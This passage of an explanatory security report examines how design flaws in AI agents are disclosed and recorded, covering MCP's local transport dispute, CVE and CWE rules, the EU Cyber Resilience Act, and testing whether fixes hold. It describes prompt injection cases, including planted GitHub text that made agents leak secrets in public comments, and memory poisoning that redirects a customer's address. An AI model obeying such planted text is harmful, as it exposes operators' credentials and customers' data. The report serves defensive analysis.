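By the time OX contacted Anthropic, the company had already given MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had founded with Block and OpenAI. Model Context Protocol (2025) announced that the foundation's board would decide on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's existing maintainers would keep control of its technical direction. So the board can't simply order a change to STDIO. The maintainers include people from other companies, such as Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft, but Tom's Hardware reported in April that Anthropic was still responsible for the official SDKs (*Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*).

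A researcher with a new concern about STDIO can now raise it more formally with MCP's Security Interest Group, which passes such topics on. According to Model Context Protocol, a working group on transports is partly responsible for isolating local processes, and the SDK maintainers are partly responsible for security defaults across the SDKs. This process is clearer than a private exchange with one company, but it divides the decision among several groups.

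The protocol's largest revision came out on July 28, 2026. The announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) covers remote connections and authorisation in detail but mentions no change to how STDIO launches programs. The revision does fix a different problem upstream by requiring clients to check which login service issued a response. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, writes that this check closes an entire class of attacks in which a client confuses one service with another. Every client can apply the same check because it has one right answer, but there is no equally simple rule for which local programs a client should start.

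The revision gave developers more to do elsewhere. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports Akamai's finding that the new version removed several risks in the protocol but left developers to protect data that clients now carry between requests. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that enforcement has moved from the protocol to developers and the machines they run. The release also requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. If the maintainers deprecated free-form commands under that policy tomorrow, developers could keep using them for at least another year.

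### Comment and Control

In the STDIO dispute, suppliers denied that there was a vulnerability. In another case from 2026, suppliers accepted reports and paid for them, but told the public little. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes an attack that the security engineer Aonan Guan named "Comment and Control" and tested with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

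All three agents work on GitHub, a site where developers store code and discuss changes to it. A project can set an agent to start automatically when someone proposes a change or reports a problem. The agent reads what that person wrote and may also have access to the project's passwords and keys. Guan showed that planted text could make an agent reveal those secrets. Techzine reports that with Anthropic's tool, the secrets appeared in a public comment, disguised as findings of the security review.

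Anthropic rated the severity critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid Guan $100. Google paid $1,337, and GitHub also paid a bounty. None of the three issued a CVE or a public advisory. A team that had locked the tool to an older version would therefore have received no signal to update it.

According to Guan's post, which the aggregator ThreatCluster copied, Anthropic blocked one system command that the attack had used and added security advice to the documentation. It also said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Blocking the command stops the reported trigger, but the advice leaves users to prevent other attacks by keeping hostile text away from the tool. That is possible in a company where only employees propose changes. It is much harder for an open-source project that invites proposals from strangers, and a security review is most useful for those proposals.

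### When a warning can count as a fix

Documentation can fix a flaw that consists of a misunderstanding. If a product is safe when used in a particular way, and people can easily use it that way, telling them may be enough. For this to work, users must see the risk when they make the decision, be able to do something about it, and be safe if they do nothing.

Anthropic's note about STDIO meets none of these well. A developer may read it, but someone using the finished product probably won't. The word "caution" doesn't specify which inputs to keep away from the command, and a developer who ignores the note gets the same behaviour. Upsonic's warning is better placed, because it appears before the developer sets up an MCP tool, but the developer still has to prevent the attack. The warning in Mem0's deployment guide was specific enough for operators to act on, but those who missed it had an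 open server until Mem0 changed the default.

MCP's rules for installing local servers with one click come closer. Cantina reports that a client must show the exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for explicit approval, so the user sees the risk and can refuse. But that approval may not mean much. The proposal behind the rules, published by Model Context Protocol, warns that people get used to running anything labelled as an MCP server. A user may also not understand the command, so the screen works better for programmers than for the shop's warehouse staff.

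Even when all three conditions hold, the person who reads the warning may not be the one who suffers the harm. The shop could accept the risk of a settings page that launches programs, and a stranger could then use that page to copy Lena's address. She saw no warning and could have done nothing to prevent this. A warning can inform the shop's decision, but if the shop goes ahead, Lena still needs protection that doesn't require her to act.

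### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union is reducing suppliers' freedom to settle these questions themselves. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024 as Regulation 2024/2847, sets security duties for manufacturers that sell hardware or software there. They must assess each product's risks and must design, develop and produce it with a level of security that suits those risks. The product must also go on the market with no known exploitable vulnerabilities and with a secure default configuration, where the assessment shows that these requirements apply. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a different default only for a tailor-made product.

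The duties continue after the sale. Throughout a support period, normally at least five years, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay, publish information about those it has fixed and have a policy for coordinated disclosure. If it learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. Good-faith research does not trigger these reports, so OX's and Guan's tests alone would not have triggered them.

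The Act's reporting duties apply from September 11, 2026, including for products already on sale. Most other duties, including secure defaults and vulnerability handling, apply from December 11, 2027. Products that reach the market before then must meet the design requirements only if their manufacturers later modify them substantially.

A design flaw can fall within the Act, which defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. That definition can apply even when the code works as designed, so a manufacturer can't escape its duties just by calling the behaviour intended. It could still argue that the risk is acceptable given the product's purpose and foreseeable use, which would reopen the argument about who controls the configuration. A warning in the manual would not settle the matter, because the Act requires manufacturers to provide a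 secure default as well as to tell users about foreseeable circumstances that create significant risks.

It is less clear who would answer for MCP itself. The specification is a document rather than a software product, and the SDKs are free and open-source software, which the Act exempts when nobody supplies it as part of a commercial activity. The Act also creates a category with lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations that provide sustained support for open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewards need a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities can't fine them. The foundation that hosts MCP might qualify. It is harder to say whether Anthropic would count as the manufacturer of SDKs that it maintains for a foundation.

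A company that sells a code editor or agent platform built on those SDKs is in a simpler position. As a manufacturer, it must take due care in choosing components, including open-source ones. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must report the vulnerability to the component's maintainers and remedy it in its own product. Once these duties apply, the company will have to protect its customers even if the maintainers reply that the behaviour is expected. The shop, which runs an agent for its own customers and doesn't sell the software, has no manufacturer's duties under the Act.

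## How the CVE system records design flaws in AI agents

A supplier can call a behaviour intended and still see it listed as a vulnerability, because suppliers don't make the final decision on CVE identifiers. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers under a single set of rules from the CVE Program. The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on August 25, 2026, and marks each rule as mandatory (MUST), recommended (SHOULD) or discretionary (MAY). Most of the rules that matter for design flaws are recommended or discretionary, so two CNAs can reach opposite conclusions about the same flaw without breaking the rules.

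### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". Neither part requires the code to depart from its design, so a design flaw can qualify as easily as a bug.

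The shop may never have written down that couriers can't redirect parcels, but both it and Lena take this for granted, so a tracking note that sends her kettle elsewhere violates an "implicit" policy. A supplier who wants to reject the report can reply that no such policy existed, and the CVE rules include no test for settling the dispute.

Other rules exclude some common reasons for refusing an identifier. CNAs must not decide solely by the type of technology, and AI is one of the examples given (rule 4.2.3). They should assign an identifier whether or not a fix is available (4.2.7). It is therefore not enough for a supplier to reply that all language models behave this way, or that nobody knows how to stop it. However, the flaw must have a security impact (4.1.2), so it is not a vulnerability if the shop's agent just recommends the wrong kettle.

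Under the CVE rules, if a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree (4.1.1). There is no matching rule for when the supplier decides that its product has none.

Rule 4.1.13 allows CNAs to treat unchanged code as newly vulnerable when standards change. Its examples are encryption methods that faster computers have made unsafe and protocols that send unencrypted text, which people once tolerated. The rule fits the STDIO dispute well, because agents now edit configuration files that only people used to edit. But the rule is discretionary, so a CNA can still apply the older standard.

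### Defaults and filters

Rule 4.1.4 in version 4.0 of the CVE Program's rules said that CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. Version 4.2.0 replaces it with a longer rule, 4.1.3, under which CNAs should count a default as a vulnerability if its effect on security is surprising or poorly documented, or if it lets an attacker exploit the product directly. But they may decline to count a default that is consistently well documented and widely known. Version 4.2.0 also warns that decisions about defaults may be disputed more than others.

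Mem0's self-hosted server shows how these provisions can conflict. Its lack of authentication allowed direct exploitation, but the deployment guide warned about it, so under the new wording a CNA could defend either calling it a vulnerability or declining to. Mem0 later turned authentication on by default, which might have settled the question in favor of a vulnerability, because CNAs should also agree that one exists when a supplier changes a default to address it (4.1.3.6). This gives suppliers a reason to leave an insecure default in place and document it thoroughly, since doing so may avoid a CVE record, whereas improving the default strengthens the case for a record against older versions.

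The rules are more lenient about settings that users change themselves. CNAs should not count a well-documented change to a default setting as a vulnerability if an authorised user made it (4.1.3.5), and version 4.0 had much the same rule. Under this rule, Langroid's unprotected mode should not have received a record, unless one accepts that it was supposed to confine the model's code.

Under CVE rule 4.1.6, getting past a filter or other "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. It can count if the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific flaw. Version 4.0 of the rules instead gave the example of a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so. If the shop buys a filter that catches most planted instructions, and an attacker rewords one until it passes, the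 filter's supplier has a good case for refusing a CVE identifier.

That case doesn't extend to the agent behind the filter. If the agent ships the kettle to a stranger, the weakness is that untrusted text could determine the address, and the filter only made this harder to exploit. A supplier that sells both the filter and the agent could describe every new attack as a filter bypass and so avoid recording the underlying flaw. The rule doesn't support that reading, but it doesn't explicitly rule it out.

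When a supplier's fix leaves some of the danger in place, a CNA may treat what remains as a new vulnerability with its own number or keep using the old one (4.2.8). This choice arises in cases such as PraisonAI, an agent framework whose first fix was incomplete. A new number alerts people who believe they have already patched and might miss a change to the old record, though reusing the old number keeps the history in one place.

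### One identifier or many

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should give two vulnerabilities separate identifiers if they are independently fixable, meaning that someone could fix one without fixing the other (4.2.11). A CNA that can't tell whether they are independently fixable should assign only one identifier (4.2.12).

Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use the functionality or specification of another product, which is the situation with MCP. It gives three outcomes:

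- If there is a secure way to use the specification, each known vulnerable implementation must have its own identifier.
- If there is no secure way, all of them must share a single identifier.
- If the CNA is unsure, it should assign separate identifiers.

The first outcome best fits the flaw in STDIO, MCP's local transport. Cantina's catalogue of approved servers is a secure way to use STDIO, so the rule requires a separate CVE number for each affected product. The twelve products in OX Security's advisory have separate numbers.

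The opposing argument relies on rule 4.2.13, which allows only one identifier for products that are vulnerable because they share vulnerable code. Many MCP products use the official SDKs, which contain the code that launches the command. If that code is the vulnerability, one identifier should cover every product that includes it, but if the vulnerability is the route by which a stranger's text reaches the code, each product has a separate one. The counting rules therefore can't settle whether the SDKs are at fault, because a CNA has to decide that before applying them.

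Separate numbers give each developer a clear signal and let each record a fix. But they cover only known vulnerable implementations. An untested product has no record, which customers may take as a sign that it is safe. No record describes the shared cause either, so someone reading LiteLLM's record would not learn that the SDK they use in another product launches commands the same way.

Prompt injection is harder to fit into the rule. For a narrow agent, such as the shop's, the design patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer a secure way to use a language model, so each vulnerable agent should have its own identifier. The researchers suspect that no such way exists yet for general-purpose agents. If they are right, the rule taken literally would require all general-purpose agents to share one identifier. Its record would have to name at least one affected product (5.1.3), and the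 list of products would need constant additions. This kind of problem is better described as a type of weakness than as a single vulnerability.

### A merging flaw under the same rules

In the Dock Road case, a stranger's false address was merged into Lena's records. If a researcher reported this to the supplier of the shop's memory software, the CVE rules would leave at least four questions open.

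The supplier could deny that its product has a vulnerability and, like Mem0, might reply that each memory is stored with its source, so the shop could have filtered memories by source. The researcher could answer that the default setting ignores sources, and that few developers would expect a merge to treat a stranger's statement the same as a customer's. Both can cite the rule on defaults, because that rule depends on how well the supplier documented the behaviour and how surprising the behaviour is.

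The number of vulnerabilities is also uncertain. The attack works because merging puts the false address beside the true one and ranking then selects it. The supplier could repair the merge by recording who is allowed to state an address, or repair the ranking by sorting by source first. Since it could do either alone, there seem to be two independently fixable flaws. But this attack needs both conditions, and interdependent conditions that cause a vulnerability should count as one (4.1.10). The rule for uncertain cases also favours a single CVE number. A single number is convenient, but it could lead the supplier to repair only one step and mark the record as fixed.

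Separate products may make the same design choice. ShadowMerge, for example, succeeded on both Mem0 and Graphiti. If the two share no vulnerable code, they should have separate identifiers (4.2.13). As with MCP, no record would then describe the design choice they share, which is to treat a match between names as enough to put two people's statements side by side.

The last difficulty is identifying fixed versions, which a record should do (5.1.5). Mem0's version 2.0.0 removed the graph that ShadowMerge attacked but still relies on ranking. Without a new test, a careful CNA would have to mark that version as "unknown", which the rules permit. Even if the record had the correct version number, a scanner that checked versions would report no problem while a false address stored before the upgrade was still in the memory.

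If a CNA still can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should err on the side of assigning an identifier (4.4.3). The rules would therefore most likely produce one identifier per product, possibly with a "disputed" tag and an explanation of the disagreement. That record would describe fairly accurately what people know about a flaw of this kind.

### The playbook and the weakness catalogue

The CVE Program has tried to give CNAs more specific guidance on AI. Its AI Working Group formed in August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) show that by January 2025 the group was drafting a position on which AI flaws should receive identifiers. The Board, which approves the CNA rules, wanted to explain the reasoning publicly before issuing formal guidance.

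On October 1, 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed the group's draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The draft focused on prompt injection and on bugs in how software loads model files. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications, not in the models, which is also NVIDIA's view. Members asked for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. They debated whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and supported a related proposal to put case studies on the CVE website.

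The playbook does not appear to have been published. The October minutes record no decision to publish it, and the August 2026 rules don't list it among other useful documents. CNAs therefore have to apply general rules to prompt injection, although the group has been working on the subject for two years.

Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the Common Weakness Enumeration's entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, in June 2024, according to a copy of the entry's history from CIRCL (2024), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The entry recommends using known attack techniques to detect the weakness. It says that reviewing the design can also be effective, but works best combined with these tests. In explaining how the weakness arises, MITRE describes applications whose design passes trusted and untrusted instructions to a model "without differentiation".

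CWE-1427 gives CNAs a standard way to classify a flaw they have decided to record. For example, an August 2026 record for Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, reproduced in the GCVE vulnerability database, opens with the catalogue's wording for this weakness. A crafted prompt could make an agent run code without asking a person for the required consent, until version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw. The case fits the CVE system easily because the consent step, like Graphiti's filter, had a defined function and failed to perform it.

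The wording of CWE-1427 is less suitable for the shop's agent. It refers to "improper neutralization" of input, which suggests that a proper method exists, and David C argues that none exists for language models. The category is an even poorer fit for the Dock Road case, in which the stranger's note contained no instruction, just a false statement that the memory accepted. An older category, CWE-345, describes that flaw better because it covers software that fails to verify where data came from or whether it is authentic.

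### When the supplier decides first

The CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign an identifier to a flaw, and that CNA is often the product's supplier. This arrangement has practical advantages. For example, curl's developers knew which versions contained the pinning flaw and could publish the record soon after the fix. An outsider would have had to work out the affected versions from the code.

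The same arrangement gives a supplier the first decision about its own mistakes. A company that regards a behaviour as intended, as Anthropic does with STDIO, can answer that there is no vulnerability. If the flaw is public and the supplier refuses or fails to answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs and can direct another CNA to assign the number. If the flaw is still private, the researcher has to start a formal dispute. A researcher who wants an independent decision quickly therefore has a reason to publish early.

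Minutes of the CVE Board (2026) from January describe a dispute of this kind without naming the parties. A supplier that was also a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) did not at first consider a reported issue to be a vulnerability. A second CNA took up the researcher's case, MITRE put the two CNAs in contact, and the second eventually published the record. The case shows that a supplier's refusal isn't final, but the researcher needed another CNA's help, and Board members acknowledged that the process relied on long email threads.

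The Board also clarified that the 72-hour expectation for assigning a CVE number begins only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists. This makes little difference for a bug such as curl's, but with a design flaw the parties are usually arguing about whether it is a vulnerability. Settling that question is the part of the process most likely to take months, and it has no comparable deadline.

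Version 4.2.0 limits the supplier's advantage in two ways. First, a CNA must now offer researchers a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that restrict publication, or it loses its right to decide first (3.2.4.2). Second, if a supplier agrees that an unpublished vulnerability exists but chooses not to assign an identifier, a researcher can, without starting a dispute, request one from a CNA of last resort, which handles cases that no other CNA covers. Comment and Control, in which three suppliers paid for reports but issued no CVE, was a similar case.

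### Anthropic and OpenAI as numbering authorities

The CVE Program has given AI companies a larger role, mainly because their models now find so many vulnerabilities in other people's software. In April 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that sponsors the program, said AI companies should be better represented in it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). By August, the program had given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported.

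The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* runs for an initial six months and ends with a formal review. Participating companies must provide reproducible evidence, have people validate the findings, and propose a fix where feasible. They may not assign CVE numbers for the products of another supplier that is itself a CNA. If the supplier isn't a CNA, they must tell it that it can choose one, and they may publish a record themselves after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

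These terms prevent the most obvious abuse, which is an AI company assigning CVE IDs to flaws in a competitor's product over the competitor's objection. This protection applies only if the competitor is a CNA for its own products. The terms have no separate rule for flaws in the companies' own agents, so the general rules on first refusal still apply. If Anthropic became the CNA for the MCP SDKs, it would make the first decision on the next report about STDIO.

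Refusing AI companies any formal role would not solve this, because the role would bring a duty to publish as well as a conflict of interest. A supplier that is a CNA for its own products must publish advisories on a page that anyone can read without logging in (4.5.2). Users affected by Comment and Control had no such advisories. The duty is valuable only if researchers can appeal the supplier's decisions quickly, which they currently can't do for design flaws.

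One condition of the pilot could exclude many design flaws. The AI company should not assign a CVE number when untrusted input could technically reach the flaw in some installation, but that kind of installation is unsupported or has little real-world relevance. The company could therefore dismiss the flaw in Mem0's server, because the documentation reserved the default setup for local development. The condition reduces trivial reports, but it also lets a supplier use its documentation to decide what counts as a flaw.

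### What the records leave out

Even when a design flaw gets a CVE number, the record may not help much. The entry for ShareLeak, a flaw in a hosted service, has no version number. The CVE rules require a special tag for products that exist only as hosted services, and they let a record use dates to identify what was affected. A date would help the shop decide which old conversations to check. But a customer still can't install the earlier version and test whether the attack has stopped working, and the supplier can change the service again without changing any number customers can see.

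Suppliers also have less reason to create these records at all. CNAs should disclose a flaw and assign an identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if other people need to act or assess their risk (CNA rule 4.2.2.2). A cloud company that has repaired its service may argue that neither condition applies. The CVE Board knew of the problem in January 2025, when it planned a conference discussion on cloud vulnerabilities and "no-action CVEs". For agents, the company's argument is often wrong, because a customer may need to look for stolen data or remove planted memories after the supplier has fixed the service.

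The number of missing records is hard to estimate. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a group of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. It identified about 1.57% of them, or roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI, and about two-thirds of those concerned traditional vulnerabilities. The CVE system may record AI flaws mostly when they resemble ordinary bugs, or most flaws in AI products may be ordinary bugs. A count of existing records can't distinguish between these explanations, and refusals like those OX received from the suppliers of several agent frameworks leave no record to count.

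CVE records can also remain incomplete after publication. The US database NVD has traditionally added details to them, a step called enrichment, so that companies can sort and search them automatically. In 2026 the number of new records forced NIST, the US standards institute that runs the database, to be selective about which ones it enriches. It moved its backlog of records from before March 1, 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled" and will enrich them only as resources allow. The backlog doesn't include vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, which NIST has always given priority.

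NIST will also stop adding its own severity score when the CNA has already supplied one, according to SecurityWeek. This avoids duplicate work but worsens the conflict of interest, because a supplier that is also a CNA can now decide whether its design flaw is a vulnerability and how severe it is, without a second score from NVD. Users can ask by email to have details added to an unscheduled record, but they have to know about the record first.

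Incomplete CVE records are likely to be a bigger problem for agent flaws than for most others. At a forum of the CVE Program (2026) in July, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat explained that incomplete product information makes it hard to tell which products contain a vulnerable component. An agent may combine a model, a memory library, an MCP client and several servers, each from a different supplier. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys asked for records to show how vulnerabilities combine into a single attack. Separate records are a poor way to describe a case like SearchLeak, which combined a prompt injection with two web bugs.

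### Other ways to record a flaw

Several projects try to record what CVE leaves out. One is the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open collection of AI failures, which Zafran describes as building a taxonomy of failures at different stages of development. AVID separates general failures from reports of particular cases, which suits a flaw such as merging records without regard to who wrote them. One entry could describe the practice, and separate reports could give the results for Mem0 and Graphiti. AVID also covers failures of ethics and performance, so an entry doesn't have to show a security breach.

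In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI systems. A report would describe the system, the conditions under which the flaw appeared, the policy or expectation it violated, and how common it is. Frequency matters for agents because the same attack may work only some of the time. A CVE record has no natural place for the fact that ShadowMerge succeeded in 90.0% of shopping cases, but a flaw report could make this its main finding. Longpre and colleagues also called for legal protection for researchers and a way to send one report to all the companies it affects, which would help when several products share a design.

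OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The system starts from the ordinary severity score and adjusts it for features of agents, such as how independently they act, which tools they can use and whether they keep memories. The shop's agent would score higher if it could book shipments without approval than if it could only draft them. The score could help the shop decide what to repair first, but it doesn't identify flaws or show whether anyone has fixed them.

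| System | What it could record about the Dock Road flaw | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | The memory product, its affected versions and any fixed version | The design choice that other products share; how often the attack works |
| CWE | The type of weakness | Which products have it and whether anyone has fixed it |
| AVID | The general failure, with a report for each product tested | A formal route for overruling a supplier that refuses to recognise the flaw |
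| AI flaw reports | The conditions, the success rate and the expectation that the agent violated | A single public number, unless someone sets up a body to coordinate the reports |
| OWASP scoring | How severe the flaw is, given the agent's tools and independence | The flaw's identity, history and remedy |

These systems complement one another, but the CVE number remains the most useful starting point because security tools and patching routines already check for it. Researchers would learn about a flaw described only in AVID, but the person who maintains the shop's server might never hear of it.

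### Whether an identifier without a fix is noise

NVIDIA objects that a CVE for an AI model usually adds "noise without delivering actionable guidance". But under CVE rule 4.4.4, a CNA that can't reach a clear decision should assign a number so that people can "identify and discuss" the issue. The same rule requires the CVE Program to consider changing its rules if a consensus develops.

NVIDIA's concern about noise has become more pressing since it published the post. Cybersecurity Dive reports that GitHub alone issued more than 7,000 identifiers in roughly the first seven months of 2026. Katie Noble, a member of the CVE Board, doubted that the program could keep up. Participants in the July forum described burnout among the people who check reports. Some complained of reports that showed no security impact or ignored what a product was designed to trust, and these take time away from serious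 reports.

Most of the noise in the CVE system comes from large numbers of doubtful or duplicate reports about ordinary code. A few dozen more records of design flaws in agents would hardly affect it. Withholding them would save little time and hide some of the flaws that users are least able to discover themselves.

NVIDIA's idea of what is actionable is also too narrow. The test in the rules is whether other people need to act *or assess their risk*, and users can do both without a patch. Following OSV's advice to keep Graphiti's tools away from models that read untrusted text is an action, and so is the shop's decision to take addresses only from customers' accounts. A record can prompt either action, and it can also show a buyer that two memory products differ in how they treat a stranger's statement. Jerry Gamblin, a researcher at Empirical Security, argued at the CVE Program's forum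 that CVE exists to solve a naming problem. If so, a flaw that nobody can fix yet may need a name more than most, because people will be discussing it for longer.

The objection to giving design flaws CVE numbers is much stronger when the flaw belongs to a whole technology. A CVE number for "language models can follow planted instructions" would apply to every agent, never change status and repeat what CWE-1427 already describes. But a number for a particular memory product that lets strangers overwrite customers' addresses would identify who is exposed and give the supplier something specific to respond to.

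The CVE system could also reduce noise without withholding CVE numbers. In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed marking whether anyone had validated a report, separately from marking it as disputed, and asking for stronger evidence where practical. For design flaws, a record could also state which kind of remedy the supplier has applied. A buyer could then tell, without reading the code, whether "Fixed in version 2.1" means that the supplier blocked one input or changed who may write an address.

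## How to verify that a fix works

After a repair, the shop could make three claims. The narrowest is that the tracking note that diverted Lena's kettle no longer does so. A broader claim is that the invariant, "text from outsiders cannot choose a shipping address", holds on every path the shop knows about, such as couriers' notes, emails, invoices and stored memories. The broadest is that the invariant holds by construction, meaning that the agent's structure prevents outside text from determining the address, even along a path nobody has thought of.

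Replaying the note is enough to test the claim about the trigger. To test the known paths, the shop has to list them and try each one. Tests alone can't establish that the invariant holds by construction, because they cover only the paths someone tried. The shop also needs an argument that every booking the program makes passes through one check, and that the check doesn't depend on how the model reacts to what it reads.

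Maintainers of ordinary software often find that a first patch was not enough. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, collected 25,113 vulnerabilities in open-source software that had linked patches. The public record listed several patches for 1,646 of them, and in 641 of those, about 2.6% of the total, an earlier patch had been incomplete. This is probably an undercount, since an incomplete fix can also lead to a new CVE number instead of a second patch under the old one. Qi and colleagues note that a report often describes only one attack path, so developers patch that one first and discover the others later. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) found a similar cause in the Linux kernel, where developers repaired one module without checking similar ones. Incomplete fixes there had an incubation period of two to seven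 months.

### A second path in PraisonAI

The agent framework PraisonAI can load tools from code on the local computer. The invariant is that an untrusted reference to a tool must not load or run local code unless the operator has opted in. CVE-2026-40287 described a violation, and the developers responded by adding a check for the opt-in. Garware tested three releases with harmless code, using both the path from the original report and a second path to the same kind of loading:

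| PraisonAI version | Path in the original report | Second path |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Violation | Violation |
| 4.6.31 | No violation observed | Violation |
| 4.6.32 | No violation observed | No violation observed |

The developers had added the check in two places but missed a third, so anyone who replayed the original demonstration on version 4.6.31 would have wrongly concluded that the flaw was gone. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44334* (2026), published on May 8, lists the remaining flaw as affecting every version from 4.5.139 up to but not including 4.6.32.

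The clean results for 4.6.32 apply only to the two tested paths. Garware mentions another path that is already public but unpatched, and did not test it because doing so would have required coordinated disclosure. The project's fix for a different flaw, CVE-2026-44336, was also incomplete, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2908* (2026). When each place that loads code needs its own check, a developer can forget one. If all loading went through a single function that made the check, developers would not have to add it in each place.

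### Why an authorised action must succeed

Garware's tests give one of three verdicts. Each test pairs a forbidden action with a control, which is an authorised action at the same point in the program:

- **Violation:** the control succeeded, and so did the forbidden action.
- **No violation observed:** the control succeeded, and the forbidden action had no effect.
- **Inconclusive:** the control failed, whatever happened to the forbidden action.

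Suppose the shop plants a test note and no parcel goes to the stranger. The redesign may have worked, but the booking tool may also have been offline, the note may never have reached the agent, or the patch may have stopped the agent from booking anything. The result is evidence that the redesign worked only if the control also succeeds, meaning that the agent books a parcel to the address on Lena's account in the same run.

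In PraisonAI, each path had a separate control, in which the harmless code had to load through that path when the operator's opt-in was on. This also confirmed that the test reached the right part of the program. Garware then checked the tests themselves in 14 scenarios, 12 with a deliberate fault, such as a failing control or evidence left over from an earlier run. All 14 scenarios produced the expected verdict.

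A drawback of the rule is that if a control fails for an unrelated reason, the verdict is "inconclusive" even when the forbidden action visibly succeeds. Garware accepts this to avoid declaring a broken system safe, but the rule only prevents that mistake if the supplier treats "inconclusive" as "not yet fixed". If a parcel does go to a stranger during a test, the shop should investigate it whether or not the control worked.

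### The wrong fixed version for CrewAI

A correct test does little for customers who have the wrong version number. CrewAI, another agent framework, has a file-writing tool that is supposed to stay inside its assigned folder. CVE-2026-37007, a flaw that let the tool write elsewhere, has a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The CVE record links to the code change that repaired the flaw but doesn't list a fixed release.

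Garware found that version 1.11.0, a stable release, still violated the invariant, although third-party databases listed only versions up to 1.10.2rc1 as affected. A user who trusted that range and moved to 1.11.0 would have kept the flaw while believing it was gone. Version 1.11.1 did not violate the invariant, but Garware doesn't claim it was the first repaired version, because the study did not test the pre-releases in between. Garware attributes the mistaken range to the databases, but OSV's *CVE-2026-37007* (2026), which imports the official record, has the same range in its description. The mistake therefore seems to have started in the CVE record.

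PraisonAI had a smaller discrepancy of the same kind. The advisories treat 4.5.139 as the release that fixed the original flaw, but in the packages users download, the check first appears in 4.5.140.

The study covers only six cases, which Garware chose by hand, partly because they were easy to reconstruct, so they can't show how common incomplete fixes are in agent frameworks. Only PraisonAI produced a disagreement between the trigger and a second path in the same version. The other five cases, in Langroid, Agno and CrewAI, compared one version before a fix with one after it. The PraisonAI test also called the loading functions directly instead of carrying out the whole attack described in the advisory, and nobody else has reproduced the study's results. Still, the PraisonAI disagreement, which the separate CVE number confirms, is enough to prove that a fix can pass the trigger test and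 fail its invariant.

### What "by construction" depends on

A claim that a fix works "by construction" requires what security engineers have called a reference monitor since the 1970s. This component checks every access against a policy, resists tampering and is small enough for people to verify. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to compare CaMeL with other systems that enforce rules outside the model. PraisonAI's first fix did not meet the first requirement because it left one path unchecked.

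Like CaMeL, even a perfect monitor enforces only what its labels and policy specify. Narisetty and colleagues point out that one such system treats unlabelled data as trusted, so a single missing label can let the wrong action through even when the system works as designed. A supplier who claims that an invariant holds by construction therefore still needs tests, mainly to check that the labels and policy are correct.

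Narisetty and colleagues complain that researchers have tested such systems mostly on fixed sets of attacks. They tested Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules. With a small open model, Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. A hand-written attack adapted to the defence did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one weak model and one attack template, and some attacks still succeeded. A language model can write Progent's rules, and if a rule is too loose, some attacks will get through even when Progent enforces it strictly.

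### What 300 clean runs prove

A copy of curl with the pinning flaw accepts the wrong key every time the conditions are met, so one test under those conditions shows whether the flaw is fixed. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same planted note may fail 99 times and work on the hundredth.

Suppose the shop tries 300 hostile notes and none of them changes an address. Let *p* be the true probability that a note succeeds. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

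(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

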